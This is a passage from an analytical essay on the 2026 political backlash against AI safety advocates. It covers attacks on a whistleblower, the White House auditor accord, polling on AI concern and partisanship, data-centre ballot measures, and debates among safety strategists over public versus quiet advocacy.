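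The spike is less impressive than it looks because of how Johnston chose the accounts. If 2,000 accounts each had a 2 percent chance of attacking safety advocates every week, about 40 would do so in the week of 8 September. A researcher who picked out those 40 would find that only about one of them had posted an attack in an ordinary earlier week. A graph of the 40 accounts would therefore show a spike even though nothing had changed. Johnston was watching the backlash as it unfolded, so his list probably leans towards people who were loud in September. He could have avoided the problem by following a list of accounts drawn up before Coxon resigned.

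His figures also need to be compared with the growth in all discussion of AI safety, because everybody was posting more about AI that month, including the advocates and their supporters. If attacks grew fivefold while all discussion of AI safety grew tenfold, attacks became a smaller share of the discussion.

Coordination is even harder to establish from tweets. People who listen to the same podcasts and invest in the same companies often say the same thing on the same day without being told to. The advocates' own posts would probably show similar clusters. Johnston admits that well-funded groups also promote concern about AI, and that they deserve scepticism too. But he leads an advocacy group himself, and had already made a similar accusation. In January, *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026) pointed to suspiciously similar posts by more than a dozen conservative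 influencers against the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to keep advanced chips out of China. If he was right about that campaign, it is evidence that some opponents organise against AI rules that have nothing to do with extinction.

The study is useful for identifying who joined in, but much weaker as a measure of how far opposition rose or who directed it. The evidence that opposition rose doesn't depend on the study's data, since the president's posts and the Pentagon's slogan are on the record.

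### What the critics said

The most detailed attack on Coxon came from Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence" and has spent decades trying to build it. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) disputes the story that Coxon was an ordinary programmer who took a fresh look at his work and was horrified. Coxon was a fellow in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to change politics, which had reportedly received money from effective altruist funds. In 2022, according to the Capital Research Center, he received $20,159 from a scholarship programme financed by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Goertzel infers that Coxon was a believer before he worked on large models, and that he timed his exit for the greatest effect with help from a practised network.

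Goertzel calls the exact sum "online gossip", accepts that Coxon is a gifted mathematician, and thinks his fear is heartfelt. There is fairly good evidence that Coxon had worried about AI for years, so he is a poor example of a sudden convert. But a scholarship in 2022 has no bearing on his main claim, which was about what people inside the laboratories believe. Hubinger confirmed that claim under his own name.

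There is little evidence of a planned media operation. Coxon told Axios, for *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would vest. He doesn't seem to have been thinking about his own advantage. A suspicious reader could reply that a sacrifice makes a better story, and that he still owned shares in OpenAI.

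The campaign also targeted groups that evaluate AI models. One was METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, which Amodei had named as the kind of organisation he wanted inside the companies. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compares such groups to the researchers who advised social media companies on disinformation. It describes a partisan class of experts who claim to care only about safety while using government ties and media pressure to become the industry's overseers. It objects that METR's chief executive has argued for open borders and that METR works with RAND, which gets more than half its money from the federal government.

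A person's views on immigration don't affect whether they can tell if a model is cheating on a test. Still, an evaluator with permanent access to every leading company would have power, and it is fair to ask who would choose it and who could dismiss it. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues from a libertarian position, without relying on anyone's motives, that fear of superintelligence is leading to decisions that leave AI less transparent and in fewer hands.

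Amodei's essay, which the White House was also answering, drew criticism from people who wanted more regulation than he did. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with him about the dangers of a commercial race but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf didn't want the industry to police itself. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, called the proposals "relatively toothless" and saw no real sign, as of 18 September, that Anthropic was slowing down.

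### From "hoax" to auditors

On 21 September Trump floated an "AI Force" that would help the technology grow but also be "looking for BAD", as Graham (2026) reports in *Trump floats ‘AI Force’ to boost industry*. On 29 September, fifteen days after the hoax posts, the administration announced a new executive order and an accord in which AI companies made voluntary commitments. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them. The order also told federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", although Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that the legal definition stayed the same.

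On 4 October Trump announced the task force, now called the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave America far behind China (Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

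Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that, under the accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, after the auditors have started work.

Outside auditors are close to the first step in Amodei's essay, and Illinois had required them by law in July. The president's allies spent September mocking the people who asked for outside scrutiny, but by December his task force was asking the companies to pay for some. However, a company that breaks a voluntary promise to the White House doesn't face the fines in the Illinois law. An administration that wants to avoid legislation might offer an accord for that reason, so the deadlines are not a clear victory for the advocates.

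### Old arguments, louder

The opponents made almost no new arguments in September. The table gives one earlier example each for four of the lines of attack that Johnston tracked.

| Line of attack in September 2026 | Earlier example |
|---|---|
| Effective altruism is a "doomer cult" | Marc Andreessen called AI risk a cult in June 2023 |
| AI safety belongs to the "woke left" | The Republican platform of July 2024 said Biden's AI order imposed left-wing ideas |
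| Nobody should trust evaluators such as METR | Howard Lutnick linked government safety testing with censorship in June 2025 |
| Existing liability law makes new rules unnecessary | Andreessen's remedy for misuse in June 2023 was to enforce existing laws |

Coxon's post can't have created the hostility, which was months or years old, and the organisations were in place too. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* reported in the spring that Innovation Council Action had Sacks's blessing and was preparing to back Republicans in the midterms. In May, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*, some of Trump's allies were asking whether effective altruists were secretly behind Humans First, a conservative campaign for government approval of powerful models. Earlier in 2026, during a dispute over military use of Anthropic's models, the Defense Department had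 accused the company of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism.

It could still have set off the campaign. The government's hostility doesn't seem to have been constant. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that in May officials were close to "a mild panic" about AI-enabled hacking. Trump's settled dislike of regulation can't explain why the government's attitude changed between then and the hoax posts.

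One possible cause of the campaign is the midterm election, which came eight weeks after Coxon resigned. Trump accused Democrats of stoking the panic and complained of a conspiracy against data centres as well as AI. Data centres were a major issue in the midterms, so he was partly responding to an anti-AI backlash that would have troubled Republicans that autumn even if Coxon had kept his job. Falling share prices may also have contributed.

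Comparing the September campaign with the response to earlier warnings is more informative than looking at the dates. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Two months later, in the same election year, Amodei wanted much the same thing from the same administration. Trump responded to Amodei with six posts about a hoax, but did not respond to the letter that way. The main difference in September was the larger audience, which gives some support to the view that publicity provokes attacks.

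But the audience had also made the request more likely to succeed. By 14 September the heads of several leading companies wanted to slow down, Cruz was frightened, and Sanders was preparing a bill. An opponent who cared only about stopping regulation, and not about how famous his enemies were, would also have attacked that week. The order of events fits this motive slightly better than it fits simple provocation. For four days there was only Coxon's warning to answer, and the replies came from podcasters and partisan websites. The president and the Pentagon joined in after Amodei asked for rules, though four days is a short time and they may just have been slower to react.

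## Polls and experiments on whether the public turned against AI safety

In the weeks after President Trump called fear of AI a hoax, most Americans told pollsters that AI worried them. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found 86 percent in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down, and 9 percent against.

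These questions were about AI and its regulation, not about AI safety advocates, whom many voters have probably never heard of. But the answers show that the public mostly doesn't share the opponents' wish for faster development and fewer rules. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about 8 in 10 thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China, two of the opponents' favourite arguments.

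More Americans also expect harm from AI than benefit. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in June and July 2026, 39 percent of adults expected AI's impact on the country over the next ten years to be negative and 18 percent expected it to be positive. Most of the rest thought the good and bad would balance.

### Worried, but about other things

The share of people who say they fear extinction depends heavily on the question. In April 2023 YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth", and 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned. In September 2026 Quinnipiac found 73 percent concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. These results do not establish a 27-point rise in concern, because something can threaten survival without ending it, and the word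 "potentially" makes it easier still to say yes.

In a survey of 3,008 registered voters reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), 27 percent thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Since 25 percent thought extinction likely but did not name AI, only about 2 percent agreed with advocates about both the risk and its priority. That share may have grown since the survey ended in early June, because AI became more salient after Jacob Coxon's resignation in September. But in Quinnipiac's September poll, people still feared human misuse of AI more than autonomous AI agents, by 52 percent to 33.

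Most people want weaker limits on AI development than the boldest advocates do. Quinnipiac found that 30 percent of respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise concluded that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. Mandatory safety standards beat a temporary ban on more powerful AI by 66 percent to 21, but the same ban beat no regulation by 63 percent to 17. These results suggest that a voter who supports a ban may only be rejecting the alternative on offer. The finding that 86 percent want a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems is less informative, because the question mentioned no cost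 and few people would object to an off switch. The institute favours regulation and recruited its sample from opt-in online panels, so its exact figures deserve some caution.

### Have the parties moved apart?

The political parties have moved since 2023, but not quite in the way AI safety advocates feared early on, which was that one party would adopt their cause and the other would then reject it.

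Republicans used to be the more worried party. Pew Research Center (2025) found that the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 46 percent in 2023 and 51 percent in June 2025. The Republican share fell by 9 points between 2023 and 2025, which left the parties about level. In an October 2025 study, Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI, and concluded that the subject was still non-partisan. Pew's trend suggests another explanation, that Democratic concern was overtaking Republican concern and the study happened to measure them when they were about equal.

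According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about human extinction from AI rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 percent to 44 percent. Conservative concern held steady through more than three years of public warnings and attacks on the people who gave them, which counts against the idea that the warnings drove conservative voters away. We can't know, though, whether conservatives would also have become more worried if their leaders had not dismissed the danger.

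The gap between the parties in 2026 depends on what pollsters ask. Quinnipiac University's March survey, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the Annenberg Public Policy Center both asked whether the government had done enough to regulate AI. YouGov (2026) asked about the speed of progress, and its *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) asked how serious the risks were.

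| Survey in 2026 | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March | Government isn't doing enough to regulate AI | 88% | 59% | 29 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Same question | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| YouGov, May–June | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | 5 |
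| AI Policy Institute, June | Mandatory standards are better than no regulation | 82% | 77% | 5 |
| YouGov, 18–21 September | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| Labow (AP-NORC), 24–28 September | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 |

The parties differ by only 5 points on whether there should be safety rules, but by more than 20 on whether the government has done enough. A Republican who answers the second question is partly judging President Trump. Trust in the government's ability to regulate AI shows a similar partisan split, which Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports reversed after Trump returned to office. The parties viewed AI companies about equally in 2024, but by 2026 Democrats' views were almost entirely negative, according to a ranking of corporate reputations cited by The Washington Times (2026).

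Republicans support safety rules but feel less strongly about them than Democrats do. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 78 percent of Republicans and 89 percent of Democrats were at least somewhat concerned about AI, but only 28 percent of Republicans were very concerned, compared with 49 percent of Democrats. A Republican senator who votes against an audit law would disappoint many constituents but probably anger few of them.

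The parties disagree more about foreign policy. Fox News (2026) found in May that 6 in 10 Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while 6 in 10 Republicans wanted it to act alone. This split is a problem for advocates of a worldwide halt, who need a treaty. The argument that safety could let China get ahead also works better on some Republicans than on others. In December 2025 Fox News found that 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to racing ahead of countries like China. *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026) reports what happened when voters were told that safety might mean China developed AI faster. Among Trump voters who don't identify with his MAGA movement, 54 percent still chose safety, but MAGA voters split evenly, 42 percent to 42. MAGA voters may be taking their view from Trump, or they may already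 have been more hawkish about China.

Neither party has yet won the trust of a majority on AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) gave Democrats a lead of 42 percent to 29 over Republicans on handling AI. In the AP-NORC survey, Democrats led by only 23 percent to 21, and 39 percent trusted neither party. Quinnipiac recorded people as seeing no difference between the parties only if they said so unprompted, which probably explains most of the discrepancy.

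### Did the September attacks change minds?

In late May and early June, 66 percent of Republicans told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly. In late September, after two weeks of posts about hoaxes and doomer cults, 54 percent gave AP-NORC the equivalent answer. At first sight, this drop suggests that the attacks on AI safety advocates worked on Republicans.

Much of this difference may come from the pollsters' methods. Only 1 percent of YouGov's respondents thought AI was moving too slowly, compared with 8 percent of AP-NORC's, and Fox News had found 6 percent in January, long before the attacks. AP-NORC's method may produce fewer "too fast" answers. But a difference in method would probably lower the "too fast" share in both parties, and the Democrats' share was 5 points higher in September, so some real polarisation is possible.

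Other evidence suggests that little changed. In March, Quinnipiac found a 21-point gap between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who were very concerned about AI. In September, YouGov found a similar gap of 24 points on whether AI's risks were very serious. Quinnipiac also asked the same question in both months, and 55 percent of adults in March and 53 percent in September expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Coxon's warning and the reply to it may have moved people in opposite directions, or most people may have paid little attention to either.

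In the AP-NORC survey, 31 percent approved of how Trump was handling AI and 67 percent disapproved. This may reflect views of Trump more than views of AI, since only 34 percent of voters in Quinnipiac's poll approved of his presidency as a whole.

### Forty of forty-one

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres. They favoured limits in 40 of them, according to Bonatesta (2026), *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures*. Voters approved 27 measures against data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to review certain large developments.

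The approved measures included five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums in Maine. Others required voters' consent for large projects or financial guarantees from developers. Nine of the 41 measures were non-binding, and 21 were in Ohio. A town usually votes on a data centre only when somebody wants to build one there and somebody else objects, so these places are not a random sample of the country. Still, winning 40 out of 41 is remarkable, and votes are harder to dismiss than answers to a pollster.

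None of the measures concerned how companies build or test AI models. An AI company could comply with all of them by building elsewhere, without providing a safety plan or audit. In *The AI backlash needs a plan*, Newton (2026) similarly argues that voters gave Democrats a strong mandate against something without agreeing on what should replace it. He expects companies to move to other states or countries in response to bans.

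The campaigns were mostly about local issues. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity bills, land use and local control among voters' concerns. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65 percent opposed an AI data centre in their community. Of those, 72 percent gave electricity costs as a reason, 64 percent water use and 41 percent noise. The pollsters offered only these three reasons, so the poll doesn't show how many opponents also feared AI itself.

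In a Politico poll described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 37 percent of respondents supported a new local data centre. Support fell to 23 percent if the centre would add $5 to people's monthly energy bills, and to 12 percent if it would add $50.

### Why anger at data centres isn't support for AI safety

If an AI company paid for its own power plant, used recycled water and gave every household in town a discount on electricity, many of its local opponents would be satisfied. A safety advocate would have gained nothing, because the company could still train the same dangerous model. If a state instead required outside audits of every frontier model, the advocate would be pleased, but the neighbours would still have higher bills. Similarly, a union might accept automation in return for retraining and generous severance pay, neither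 of which would make a powerful AI system easier to control.

Annenberg provides the best evidence that these attitudes are separate, because it interviewed largely the same people twice. Between its surveys in February–March and June–July 2026, opposition to new local data centres rose from 49 percent to 61 percent. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by only 2.5 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of −2.1 to +7.2, so it may not have changed at all. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country fell slightly, also by less than the margin of error. If all three answers reflected a single feeling about AI, we would expect them to have moved together. The test is imperfect because people who already thought the government was doing too little could not give a stronger answer.

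The AI Policy Institute found that 57 percent of voters wanted to ban data centres from their area when the only alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, but only 38 percent did when the alternative came with mandatory guardrails. Some people who oppose data centres may therefore be objecting to unregulated AI, and advocates could try to win them over. But the guardrails included worker retraining as well as protection against extreme risks, so it isn't clear which of them reduced support for a ban. The guardrails also didn't satisfy the 38 percent who still wanted one.

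### An experiment that would test the opponents' arguments

Ordinary polls can't show whether attacks on AI safety advocates persuade anyone, because people choose which politicians and podcasts they listen to. Someone who often hears arguments against "doomers" probably disliked them already. Hoes and Gilardi avoided this problem by assigning headlines at random, but they were testing whether extinction warnings distract readers from other harms. The experiments on gay rights are a closer model because they looked for a backlash after a news story.

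A direct test would describe the same bill to everyone, such as a requirement for yearly outside audits, and randomly divide people into four groups:

1. The first reads only about the bill.
2. The second also reads that its sponsors fear human extinction.
3. The third reads the same warning, followed by Trump's reply that the danger is a hoax.
4. The fourth reads about the bill and is told that Trump's task force has asked companies to hire outside auditors, which is true.

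If the second group supported the bill less than the first, the warning itself would have reduced support. If support fell further in the third group, that drop would measure the effect of the attack. The fourth group would show how far Republicans follow their party's leader when he favours a safety measure.

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in support from 65 percent to 60 percent between any two groups, such an experiment would need about 1,470 people in each group (7.84 × (0.65 × 0.35 + 0.60 × 0.40) / 0.05²), or nearly 6,000 in all. Detecting the same fall among Republicans alone would require that many Republicans. The AI Policy Institute's survey had about 339. Split into two groups, that is enough to reliably detect only a difference of about 15 points or more. Researchers should also question everyone again a month later, since a change of mind that fades within days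 is unlikely to affect an election.

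## What AI safety strategists said about going public

People inside the movement argued at the time about how the public and the industry would behave if AI risk advocates stayed quiet, which polls can't show. Some made predictions early enough to check. Most were also defending a strategy they had already chosen, so what they said before the events is better evidence than what they said afterwards.

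### Two worries from 2023

In 2023 one member of the movement praised the recent coverage of AI risk but feared that it had come too early. If dangerous AI was more than ten years away, then by 2028 people would have had years of useful AI and some ordinary harms, and the extinction warnings would look as foolish as old predictions that the world was about to run out of resources. Politicians who had repeated the warnings would be embarrassed and hardest to persuade just as the danger became real. The member suggested admitting that nobody knew when dangerous AI would arrive, and staying on good terms with AI ethics researchers, who would probably look right in five years. Others replied that AI would keep improving, so hardly anyone would remember 2023 as a false alarm.

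*AI scares and changing public beliefs*, also from 2023, compares AI with climate change, where about half the public grew more sceptical as scientists grew more certain. The essay argues that this happened because people gain socially by agreeing with those around them, and so look for reasons to reject what outsiders tell them. It says an advocate who sounds 99 percent certain of doom gives them such a reason, because they can dismiss anyone that sure as a crank.

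Both writers wanted public advocacy to continue. The first wanted more modest claims, and the second was looking forward to the next AI scare as a chance to persuade people politely.

### Leicht's case against a popular movement

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, became the most persistent critic of going public. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024), he argued that advocates had tried to push through too much when ChatGPT gave them an opportunity. He explained his reasoning in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, published in February 2025, days after Vice President Vance's speech in Paris.

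In 2023, he argued, politicians knew they didn't understand AI. Experts who explained it to them could add their own warnings, and this persuaded Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister. By 2025 politicians believed they understood AI, and they could look up which side an expert had taken on SB 1047. Safety policy had become "Dem-coded enough to suffer political retaliation", but the Democrats showed no interest in campaigning on it.

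Leicht didn't think advocates could simply return to private persuasion, because Congress passes bipartisan laws unnoticed only when they impose little burden. If a law imposes a heavy burden, one party has a reason to publicize and attack it. He also warned against "poisoned wins", such as state AI laws, because opponents would blame safety advocates for every clumsy provision in them.

In September 2025, two weeks before Yudkowsky and Soares published their book, Leicht argued against a mass campaign in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. Leicht's argument was that a movement needs a demand that stays the same for years, as the campaign to leave the European Union had, but useful AI policy changes with the technology. A movement founded to demand a pause at GPT-4's level would already have been asking for something unworkable. It would also have no measure of progress comparable to road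 deaths for a road safety campaign. Members who had joined out of anger about jobs or the environment would therefore tend to take it over.

His most original argument concerns fake grassroots support, or astroturf. Legislators care about 5,000 angry callers mainly as a sign of what other voters think. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that voters in her state are angry about AI. She believes that 80 percent of angry states would produce that many calls, but only 10 percent of calm ones would. The calls should raise her estimate to 89 percent. If she then learns that paid organisers can produce the same calls in 60 percent of calm states, her estimate should be only 57 percent. Callers who acted on their own lose influence too, because she can't tell them apart.

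Leicht also feared that protesters would damage researchers' reputations. Studies of other movements suggest that militants can help moderates if the public sees the two as separate. AI safety groups often share donors, so he thought opponents would easily connect them.

He preferred small organisations that speak for one constituency, such as artists or young people, and gave Encode as his model. Encode is an awkward example because it had sponsored SB 1047, and OpenAI had already subpoenaed it by the time he wrote. Its founder, Sneha Revanur, also takes a less selective approach, saying in an interview published by Zershaaneh Qureshi, "If you do everything, you will win."

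### Ngo on gathering power

Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, explained the hostility differently. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), he called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that its members tended to do things that increased their power, whatever their motives. They raised a great deal of money, sought influence in governments and companies, favoured job and grant applicants who shared their concerns, recruited students, and tried to keep some research and models from being released.

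Outsiders can't inspect motives, and selfish people also claim to mean well, so outsiders often ignore the arguments for a policy and ask who would gain power from it. Ngo attributed hostility of several kinds to this habit, including criticism of billionaire philanthropy, conspiratorial journalism about AI safety, and the rise of an accelerationist movement devoted to open-source AI. He expected the struggle over AI to get harder as AI became more important, because people who are extremely good at winning power would join in.

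Ngo's argument counts more against the quiet norms than against publicity. Advocates did most of the things on his list in private, and he recommended informing the public because it looks less like a grab for power. A later review on the same page objected that he had underestimated American partisanship. The reviewer thought that AI safety would become polarised once enough people cared about it, however cooperative advocates were, and that advocates would have to accept some polarisation to get laws passed.

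*We are fighting a shared battle* draws the opposite lesson about power. It argues that AI companies already have power, so the people they endanger need a coalition strong enough to oppose them. Ngo conceded that nobody gets anything done without some power. But a coalition big enough to regulate OpenAI will also look threatening to OpenAI's investors.

### The case for bluntness

MIRI was slow to adopt its public strategy. It began to scale back its technical research in late 2020 and 2021, but turned to communications and governance only in 2023. If its leaders are right that time is short, the two-year delay was a serious setback.

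In May 2024 MIRI explained why it wouldn't soften its message. It argued that legislators usually compromise, so they would weaken a halt until it was useless unless they understood why a full halt was necessary. MIRI expected them to pass a strong enough law only once they believed that building superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children. It added that staff at many other organisations agreed in private but said something milder in public. It accepted that some officials would stop inviting it to meetings.

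In mid-2025, MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argued in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that listeners copy the speaker's embarrassment. He describes a dinner where advocates were urged to speak their minds to an elected official, and the boldest of them suggested that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years, was a bigger worry.

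Soares also cited the endorsements for his book as evidence. He and Yudkowsky had approached about seven national security professionals, and five praised it strongly. But most of the elected officials they asked declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book privately would do so in public. The quiet strategy had already been producing this kind of private agreement for years.

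SB 1047 shows how hard it is to learn from a single defeat. A friend of Soares who had helped draft the bill thought it was slightly too controversial and that a weaker version might have passed. Soares thought it was too timid. He found it natural that politicians had treated it as an ordinary attempt to regulate a new industry, because it seemed "fishy" for people who expected everyone to die to ask for as little as annual reports.

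The friend's argument has held up better so far. Governor Newsom signed the weaker SB 53 a few months later. Soares also understated what SB 1047 required, since it would have barred companies from releasing unreasonably dangerous models. But he and his friend were hoping for different things. Although SB 53 is a success for someone who wants a safety law, it is nearly worthless to someone who thinks only a worldwide halt will prevent extinction.

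### 112 signatures

ControlAI tried speaking bluntly to legislators. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) recalls that policy experts had told the group it couldn't raise extinction or binding regulation with politicians. By February 2026 it had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, and 112 had supported its campaign. Alfour, who devised the plan, concluded that persuasion was the easy part and that most politicians had never heard of the danger. He accused the AI safety community of informing the public "10 years too late" because its members always found something more respectable to do, such as evaluating models or working at Anthropic.

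*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* puts the total at 125 after sixteen months. ControlAI started with no contacts and had about three full-time policy advisers. The paper ranks the campaign among the fastest in recent British politics. It discloses that it was written by members of an organisation that some ControlAI staff founded.

A sceptic who replied to *The Spectre haunting the AI Safety Community* counted only 35 members of the House of Commons among the 112 politicians, or about 5 percent of the chamber. The others sat in the House of Lords or in the Welsh, Scottish and Northern Irish legislatures. The sceptic looked up five of the 35 and found that only one had said anything about superintelligence. Another reader distinguished "fake" political acts, such as signing a vague statement, from "real" ones, such as passing a law that costs companies a lot of money.

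The signatures show that the experts who said politicians would refuse to listen were wrong. They are weak evidence about opposition, because a British legislator's signature does an AI company no harm and gives it no reason to fight. ControlAI also counts two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament among its results. It ultimately wants to ban artificial superintelligence (ASI), as the title of its *USD50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* shows. One reader objected to the plan by drawing a distinction between political disagreements caused by mistakes and those caused by conflicting interests. Information can correct mistakes, but it won't change the mind of somebody who understands the danger and still stands to profit.

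There is also evidence that talk of extinction works badly on the wider public. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries. The survey found that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67 percent to 36 percent in two years. Warnings became more common over the same period, but this doesn't show that they caused the fall, and the drop is so large that the two surveys may not have asked comparable questions. Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, meanwhile, found that most Americans were concerned about human survival.

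### Protesters and ordinary voters

Pause campaigners think the quiet strategy relied too much on trusting the companies. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, quoted in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, says climate campaigners learned long ago not to let an industry set the terms of debate. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from the campaign against slavery, which also faced an entrenched and profitable trade. Abolitionists formed their committee in 1787 and combined lobbying with popular support. Parliament banned the slave trade twenty years later and slavery itself about three decades after that, which is too slow for anyone who expects superintelligence within ten years.

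These campaigners count attention as progress. Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office for a week because he thought a company could ignore a one-day protest. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, gives the example of Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads and annoyed many drivers. The group said it had failed, but Rogers's organisation credits it with drawing attention to home insulation and helping more moderate groups win policy changes. De Simone nevertheless agrees with Leicht about one danger, and says AI must avoid the kind of partisan division seen over climate "at all costs".

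Other advocates want to recruit people who have never thought about superintelligence. Transformer described a San Francisco protest in March 2026 that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men. Alex McCoy, who organises the left for the campaign group Humans First, argued that safety advocates could never match the industry's money without allies who care about jobs, surveillance and children. He wants a coalition that politicians have to bargain with. Leicht feared that such allies would take over, but McCoy answered that Congress will legislate anyway and that organised groups will decide what the law contains.

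Broad campaigns are hard to control. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to lead its public engagement. It parted with him about two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted his words and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut AI development down.

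### What the quiet years achieved

Before 2023 the quiet strategy produced experts, organisations and jobs, but hardly any rules. Advocates built a research field and, as Ngo notes, helped found three leading AI companies. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong". He was one of 17 prominent AI safety experts in a survey that Transformer dates to about 2024. Their main complaints about their own community were that its arguments were too theoretical and that it was too insular.

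The victories that people usually credit to quiet persuasion came after ChatGPT and the open letters. Sunak founded Britain's AI Safety Institute and held his summit in 2023, President Biden signed his executive order on AI that October, and the European Union passed its AI Act in 2024. Leicht is probably right that private conversations mattered to Sunak, but they took place while newspapers were covering AI heavily. The quiet years produced people who knew what to propose, but a prime minister probably would not have made time for them in 2019.

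Alfour's claim that advocates lost ten years is no easier to prove. Had they gone public in 2016, they would have been asking voters to fear AI at a time when it could play Go. They might have built organisations and trained spokespeople, and the public would at least have known who they were. But they might also have inspired more companies like OpenAI.

Discretion later helped opponents. For years 80,000 Hours advised ambitious young people to work at the leading AI companies and change them from within. Goertzel called this "playbook" the key to Jacob Coxon's resignation, although he also said it wasn't a stupid idea. Someone who joins a company with private worries and leaves with a public warning can easily look like an infiltrator. Effective altruists face the opposite criticism from people who want AI stopped. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams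 (2026) considers the movement too close to AI companies and wants "humanists" to take over.

Yet much of what opponents exposed, such as this career advice and Open Philanthropy's grants, was already public. Few people outside the movement had read about either, so many first heard about the network from somebody who disliked it. Advocates could have avoided that by introducing themselves earlier, but opponents could still have complained that a handful of rich donors paid for most of the work.

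### How the forecasts turned out

| Forecast | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 2023, an early critic of the coverage: if dangerous AI is far off, the alarm will look silly by 2028 | Too early to say, but leading AI executives now share some of the alarm |
| 2023, *AI scares and changing public beliefs*: forceful warnings may polarise the public | Partly right. Liberals became more worried about extinction, while conservatives stayed where they were |
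| July 2024, Ngo: people skilled at winning power will join the struggle over AI | Right |
| February 2025, Leicht: Democrats won't make AI safety a priority in 2026 | Mostly right. Data centres got more attention |
| February 2025, Leicht: state laws aren't worth the enemies they make | Half right |
| Mid-2025, MIRI: politicians and neighbours may take extinction seriously by the end of the year | Too early by about nine months |
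| September 2025, Leicht: opponents will dismiss public support as astroturf | Right about the charge, with little sign of damage |
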